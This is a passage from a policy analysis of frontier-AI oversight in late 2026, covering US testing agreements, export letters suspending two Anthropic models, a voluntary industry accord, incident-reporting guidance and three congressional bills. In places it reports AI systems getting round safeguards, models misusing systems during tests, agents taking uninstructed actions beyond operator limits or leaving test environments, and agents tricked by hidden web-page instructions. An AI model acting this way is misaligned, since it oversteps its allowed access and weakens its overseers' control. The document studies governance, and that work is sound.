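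The developer normally sees the findings first and decides what to do about them. Some also become public. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The first report, published about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, found that testers could usually get round its built-in safeguards. Neither institute could have delayed the release. The UK institute has said that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

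Executive Order 14110 relied on a statute but lasted less than 15 months. The testing agreements remained in place after its repeal, probably in part because both sides benefit from them. The government learns about upcoming models, and the company gets free help from people skilled at breaking into systems.

### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI later judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

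The restriction was Anthropic's own decision, and another company with a similar model could have released it to everyone. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, tried to involve the government in such decisions without creating a legal duty. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests of hacking ability, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

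- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. The government could start testing on 30 January, two months before general release. It would have about 20 working days before the partners got the model, roughly the testing time described as appropriate for most risks in the EU's code of practice. But "up to 30 days" has no lower limit, so three days would also fit the framework.

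Using hacking ability as the trigger avoids the main weakness of California's threshold, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is still covered if it hacks well enough. But the tests are secret, so developers cannot run them themselves, and a developer that never asks the NSA may never find out that its model qualifies.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to reveal the risks. The order provides no new money. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and the results of test attacks on their own models. The government would then hold sensitive details about the most capable models, and that information would be an attractive target for spies.

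The order also gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and gives NIST only a consulting role. This makes sense for tests of hacking, where the NSA has more experience than anyone else in government. But the same agencies also want to use the models, so they are not ideal judges of whether a model is safe to release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff.

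The order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get defensive tools and, where appropriate, the covered models themselves. A hospital might therefore receive a model to search its network for weaknesses. Government testers would have examined how well that model can hack, but not how well it does other hospital work, such as writing discharge letters.

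### Export licences for two models

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department in effect required a licence for two models.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported, and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic had concluded that it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release.

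Export controls have long been used to keep military and dual-use technology from other countries. They also apply inside the United States, where the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a news-summary site, describes Commerce's directive to Anthropic as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mills, the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and was prompted by a reported way of getting past the models' safeguards. The directive itself gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Without those details, a company has to guess what it must fix.

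Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Commerce relaxed the ban to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. Mills puts their number at roughly 100. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In a post that day, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access on 1 July.

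For those 18 days, Anthropic needed government approval to offer the models to foreigners. Commerce approved one group of users before the others, much as the June order had proposed for willing companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

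The episode also shows that export controls can cut off harmless uses of a model along with the ones that raised concern. Any hospital whose letter-writing software ran on Fable 5, for example, would have lost that software on a Friday night. Export controls would also have done little to restrict an open-weight model, because US export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can already download.

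Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop releases, but argued that this power should belong to a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A letter to one company that states no reasons falls well short of that standard.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration returned to persuasion on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord with four steps. These include putting "robust internal controls" in place, hiring an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work,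 and setting up a board committee to read the reports of internal and external auditors.

The controls are supposed to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from hacking into other systems. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the staff who oversee the models should also have enough authority to do so. The EU's code of practice has a similar separation of duties but describes it in far more detail. The accord's six signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which signed it.

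The accord relies on a company's own auditors and directors, whereas government staff examine the model under the testing agreements. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to take them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way of enforcing it. He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

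The accord suggests that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. But Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

### "Not optional"

In early October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

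The force made its first demand on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems during tests. According to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The statement adds that the process is "not optional" and that the force will not tolerate late notification. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

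However, the demand is weak as a legal duty. The statement cites no statute and mentions no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the September accord, but that accord was voluntary and its four steps do not include reporting incidents to the government. The statement also does not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" means immediately after the event or after the company notices it. For the Anthropic incidents, these dates were months apart.

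Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that at its first formal meeting the force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, and that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance the next day. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force is working to a 120-day timetable.

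The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, which makes the definition much broader than SB 53's. The guidance also covers near misses. Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

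The control incidents described in the guidance do not include cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. The distinction helps investigators because the two problems need different fixes. But the October demand covers any incident involving a company's models, so a company must report both.

The supposedly compulsory demand is vague, while the document precise enough to follow is voluntary. A developer that wanted to cooperate would probably use the voluntary definition to decide what to report, but one that did not could argue that it never had a clear duty.

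Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Kolt and colleagues suggested safe harbours to address this problem. It is more serious here because one of the force's leaders also heads an agency that can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices.

### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The September accord contained no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House's statement.

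| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

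A company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor that helps to write those standards will later be judging its own work. If the company writes them alone, it can pass the audit by choosing low ones, a weakness that California's law shares.

The deadlines are also mostly for appointing people and holding meetings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges are still voluntary. A company could meet every date in the table and still release a new frontier model in February that no auditor had examined.

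### How voluntary the arrangement is

Descriptions of US policy at the end of 2026 differ widely. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. That is partly true, but the June order rules out using its own framework to require approval, and the September accord has no penalties.

No general rule makes developers wait before releasing a model. A company can decline the 30-day review, and the order gives the NSA no way to punish it for declining. It can also stay out of the accord, as most AI companies have. Even the six signatories have not promised to wait for the government's consent.

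But the June order limits only what its own section on frontier models authorises. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports. Commerce has now used this power against a model on sale, with immediate effect and without giving detailed reasons. A developer with a strong new model has to take this into account when the NSA invites it to share the model early. Sharing the model lets officials raise concerns before customers depend on it, while a developer that refuses may face sudden export restrictions after release.

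The rules as a whole therefore do not amount to an approval requirement, but the developer of a very capable hacking model may face one in practice. The White House calls the October demand mandatory, but the announcement created no fine. A company that ignored it would risk public criticism and perhaps the loss of government contracts. It is untested whether Commerce would use an export letter to punish a company for refusing a review or hiding an incident. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models affects companies' compliance with the voluntary framework.

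The UK institute has no comparable power to back its requests, so it depends more on being useful to developers. Companies also have less reason to fear what it might do with a bad test result.

### For and against relying on agreements

Agreements are quicker than legislation. The administration went from the accord to dated commitments in nine weeks, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Speed is valuable when models' hacking ability can jump between releases, as it did with Mythos Preview. The institutes can also change their tests as soon as models outgrow them, without waiting for a legislature.

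Secrecy can also be an advantage. Publishing a test of whether a model can break into a power company would give criminals a list of promising methods, and developers could train their models to do well on the test. Government testers also know things about weapons and computer attacks that they cannot share with a private auditor. Companies may show these testers more than they would show a regulator that could fine them for what it found. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

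Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Their point is strongest for the most expensive duties. Hiring an auditor is cheap, but delaying a model by two months is expensive if a rival releases one in the meantime, and nothing in the accord would make the rival wait too.

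Unequal treatment is a separate problem. Commerce sent its June letter to one company, and outsiders cannot check whether other developers had equally dangerous models. The Cato Institute fears that an approval agency would punish companies the government dislikes, and that concern applies even more when officials can act by letter. A statute would at least apply the same test to every developer, and a court could review whether the agency had followed it.

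The agreements' biggest weakness as a source of protection is the lack of a public record. The NSA's tests are classified, and reporters saw Commerce's letter of 26 June only because someone showed it to them. If an institute publishes nothing about the models it examines, a software firm choosing between two models cannot tell whether either was tested, let alone whether it passed. Without revealing dangerous methods, the government could publish much more, including which models it examined, for how many days, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the developer fixed the problems before release.

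## Bills before the US Congress

Under the voluntary agreements, the US government can test a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. Congress has considered changing this since December 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and required developers of frontier models to get its approval before release. The office would have considered chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, which do not depend on who buys the model. The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

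Three bills on frontier models were before Congress in December 2026, and none of them is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer must wait for the result.

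### The FRONTIER Act: three sizes of developer

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has since produced a revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the tier below it.

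| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publishes a report on each new model by release, and reports critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publishes a safety framework, hires an auditor every year, registers, and sends summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
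| Very large | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hires a licensed independent verifier |

The size test in California's SB 53 is based only on revenue, so a well-funded company with few customers can avoid most of the law's duties. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is much lower and would cover more of these companies. But a developer would count as large only if it met both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a company that had spent $5 billion on its models and earned $40 million would not need a safety framework, however dangerous its models were.

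The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill would require officials to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the thresholds. But such improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Congress would have to change the law to cover such models.

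To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to register its names, offices, main owners and contacts. Commerce would publish a list of registered companies. The software firm behind the hospital's discharge letters could check that a developer was on the list, but would find no information there about particular models. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of what a large developer typically spends on AI.

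The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California's law does not do. The company would still identify the level of risk at which it acts, and would explain how it uses its assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had kept to its framework. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings.

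Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's, because theft of a model's weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt. Many of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 would probably have qualified. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model that left its test environment for an hour and then stopped was never out of control.

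### Licensed verifiers

An auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the independent verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, which is harder.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan to Commerce describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. Commerce could grant the licence only if the verifier was independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan was adequate. A very large developer would hire a licensed verifier and give it access to its records, staff and systems. The assessment would cover internal use as well as release.

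The verifier would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold a bad report. The company would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven to judge whether they were adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. It would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

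The verifier could not block a model's release. If its reports were due in January and July, a company could release a new model in March without waiting for the July report. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, but the company would not have to withhold the model in the meantime.

The verifier would measure the company against an unusual standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This avoids the problem of a regulator that considers only danger, but it requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose a model could contribute to an attack causing $1 trillion of damage. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the expected loss is:

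10^12 × 10^-6 = $1 million

If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion, which might not be trivial beside the revenue of a very large developer, although the earlier figure is. Two competent verifiers could easily produce estimates as far apart as these for an event that has never happened.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's.

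The secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the order took effect on 1 March 2028, the company could ask for a hearing until 11 March, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest, unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order containing written findings. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review the provisional order until a final one was in place, so a company might lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the case. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison.

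The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That procedure would give developers much more protection than Anthropic had when it received the Commerce Department's export letter in June 2026. However, officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, could apparently still use export controls.

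An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who independently downloaded an open-weight model could apparently keep using it.

### From overriding state laws to leaving them alone

Pre-emption, the federal override of state law, has changed more than any other part of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. That draft proposed setting state laws aside for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that its sweeping override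 made it harmful on balance.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July text was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies and people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

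Those three areas cover most of what SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws do. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers falls outside them and would probably survive. It is unclear whether a law already in force imposes "new" obligations. If it does, the override would apply immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. California could then lose its power to enforce safety frameworks months before the federal duty began.

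Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also contains no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three current bills. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act.

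The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act differ mainly in what happens if the government does not act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release its model unless the government finds an imminent catastrophe. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer cannot release it until the regulator agrees, so the developer has to convince the regulator and has the same reason to educate it that drug makers have with the FDA.

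The Act also separates testing from the final decision. The regulator would not need enough staff to repeat every test, but it would need people who could judge the quality of a report.

*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) praises the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and argues that a law should require every company to accept them. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this proposal.

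### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the company

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of this bill on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. According to the press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The release describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

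Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use fills a gap in most approval proposals, and would give a model something close to a reactor's operating licence.

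The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make developers specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Inputs might include the number of chips used for a training run. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but a developer with better algorithms could build a much stronger model without using more chips. Limiting capabilities requires a scale to measure them, and the size of an improvement depends on the scale chosen. For example, a model that improves from 96 to 98 per cent on a hacking test gains two points but halves its failures. The wording appears to let the developer specify the limit, so the limit's effect would depend largely on whether CAISI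 could reject a lenient one.

Finally, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, that company could seek compensation even if no official had noticed the danger. Liability is less useful for the worst disasters, because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and the money would come too late for anyone who died.

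### A fixed review period, and other Senate plans

In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill that would have given reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. That is about 32 working days, enough for the 20 days of testing in the EU's code of practice plus about two weeks to act on the results. Unlike the voluntary US framework's "up to 30 days", a fixed period would have guaranteed reviewers time and let companies know how long to plan for, though access alone does not give anyone the power to refuse a release.

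That month, Stan (2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and made federal law override state AI laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar seemed a long way from a deal.

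### One model under three bills

Suppose that all the duties in each bill are in force and a very large developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The company wants its engineers to start using the model on 1 May and its customers to start on 1 July. In April, its tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and assumes that the other two bills also cover the model.

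| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before internal use | The developer, while a verifier reviews its practices | The approval requirement does not apply yet | Government evaluators |
| Who tests before release | The developer, while a verifier reviews its practices | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The regulator | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the commerce secretary does not block it |
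| What happens on refusal | There is no approval to refuse, but an emergency order can stop the model | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased |

The SAFE AI draft gives the government the most influence during training. It would have let CAISI require limits on the chips used or on how much of the research the company handed over to AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company needs a current registration and a safety framework, but no permission to train. The MONITOR Act requires approval at a later stage.

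Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would decide on 1 May whether the hacking result should delay internal use. If the verifier thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it would not delay the engineers' use of the model. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would have tested the model first and seen the result. If the model fell short of the standards, the company would have to improve it before using it.

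Under the FRONTIER Act, the company can publish its report and release the model on 1 July. To stop the release, the commerce secretary would need to find that a catastrophe was present or impending, and the model's skill at hacking might not be enough to support that finding. Under the MONITOR Act, the company has to wait for the regulator, which can block the release by finding the evidence inadequate. The SAFE AI draft also allows a refusal, but the secretary has to act to stop the release.

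If someone found a way around a model's safeguards after its release, the government could still issue an emergency order to stop the company from offering it. With an open-weight model, the order would come too late for copies already downloaded. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would therefore protect against a dangerous open-weight model much better than emergency orders alone.

None of the three systems would probably catch the hospital's missing drug allergy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, does not appear to cover an omission. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule might help the patient, but a court would have to decide whether leaving out an allergy is an "action" against a third party.

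### Can a company pay its own checker?

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to hire its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please the company. Few developers would qualify as very large, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison than Boeing's employees, who checked their own company's aircraft. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

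The bill partly addresses this. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent or if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. But another provision would weaken these incentives. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

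Some immunity is reasonable, because few organisations would check a frontier model if a single mistake could bankrupt them. But it would be better for the regulator to assign each company a verifier and pay the verifier from compulsory fees, so that the company could not choose a lenient verifier or threaten to replace a strict one.

The SAFE AI draft avoids the conflict by using government evaluators. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. It says that a few small organisations do much of the best independent work but have to negotiate for access to models, and that licensing would attract money and talent to the field.

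More money would probably produce better tests, but it would not solve the problem in the first few years. Commerce has to decide whether a verifier's methods are adequate before granting a licence, and it cannot judge that well until it knows what a good test looks like. It would learn this faster if some of its own staff ran tests too, so combining private verifiers with government evaluators seems better than using either alone.

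### Staff and delay

All three bills assume that Commerce can hire people whom AI companies also want and usually pay much more. The SAFE AI draft would require the most staff, since evaluators would work inside every covered company. The MONITOR Act would require fewer testers, but a shortage of reviewers would directly delay releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage would mostly lead to unread reports. That bill charges companies fees, but only to cover the cost of the registry.

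CAISI and the UK institute already test frontier models, so the government would have some experience to draw on. But testing every model by a legal deadline and defending the results in court would be much harder than testing a few by agreement.

Requiring approval also delays customers' access to useful models. If each review took 45 days, a company that releases a model every four months would spend more than a third of that time waiting, although it could use the wait to prepare its service. The delay would do more harm if the model could help companies find and fix flaws in their software. Regulators could reduce that harm by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A short legal deadline would also help, as long as models were not automatically approved when the regulator missed it.

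Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI draft's biggest problem, because the emergency powers would begin almost at once but most other measures only after 18 months. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and companies would get another year after it licenses the first suitable one. Even if Commerce granted that licence on the day it finished the rules, the verification requirement would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

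Congress could put duties in place sooner by starting with those that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents and giving government testers access to models before release. Evaluators could use imperfect tests for the first year and describe the results as provisional.

### Whether the rules favour large companies

A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost of audits, verifiers and delays more easily than a new rival can. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to keep these costs from putting smaller companies at a disadvantage. A release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says the bill lets smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with unnecessary federal red tape. Developers in the lowest tier would mainly publish reports on their models and report incidents.

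The tiers protect small companies, but a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. Requiring approval could instead harm small companies, since a start-up with one model may run out of money while it waits. A regulator could waive fees for small developers and review their models first, while still requiring the tests for weapons and hacking.

Large companies may gain an advantage by helping to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Lawmakers need developers' advice because developers know more about their models than Congress does, but developers also have an interest in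 mild rules and in rules that apply equally to competitors.

### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of overriding state law say developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules for the same model. A developer cannot easily train one version for California and another for Utah, so a strict state could in effect set the policy for the whole country. Scott Peters, a Democratic representative who backed the July bill, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

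A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund opposes this. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asks Congress to set a strong minimum and let states go further. It also asks for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards written by the government instead of the companies. It warns against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

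The objection that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for disclosure rules than for most kinds of regulation. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, and a company can send much the same incident report to all three. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also set the same 72-hour deadline. The extra cost of complying with several laws is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

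Conflicting decisions on approval, unlike differing reporting duties, cannot be resolved by filing another form. For example, the federal regulator might approve a model that California orders its developer to shut down. A federal law could let states keep their own rules on reporting, auditing and employee protection, but have one regulator decide whether a model is safe to release nationally. This would be fair to the states only if the federal review was at least as strict as the state law it replaced. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have removed state duties without requiring any federal approval.

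### Prospects

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats take control of both houses that month. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to pass a bill of their choosing.

A Democratic majority should help Schiff and Trahan, but President Trump could veto what Congress passes. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills with formal support from both parties, and only one Republican backs it. Another Republican, House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie, said in October that he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 March 2027 with its present timetable, the government could almost immediately order a dangerous model to stop, but most of the other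 rules would not apply until September 2028.

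## China's filing before public release, and South Korea's framework law

The MONITOR Act would make US developers wait for approval before they release an advanced model. China has had a similar requirement for public chatbots and image generators since 2023, although it calls the process "filing" and mainly tests for forbidden content. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, applies to far fewer models and lets developers release them without approval.

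### Which services China covers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other national bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing.

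Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that this generally covers all generative AI products open to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that a service sold only to businesses may count as public if those businesses use it to answer their own customers. A trial version may also count once it has enough users. A letter-writing tool that only a hospital's doctors use is probably outside the measures, while a chatbot that answers patients' questions is probably covered.

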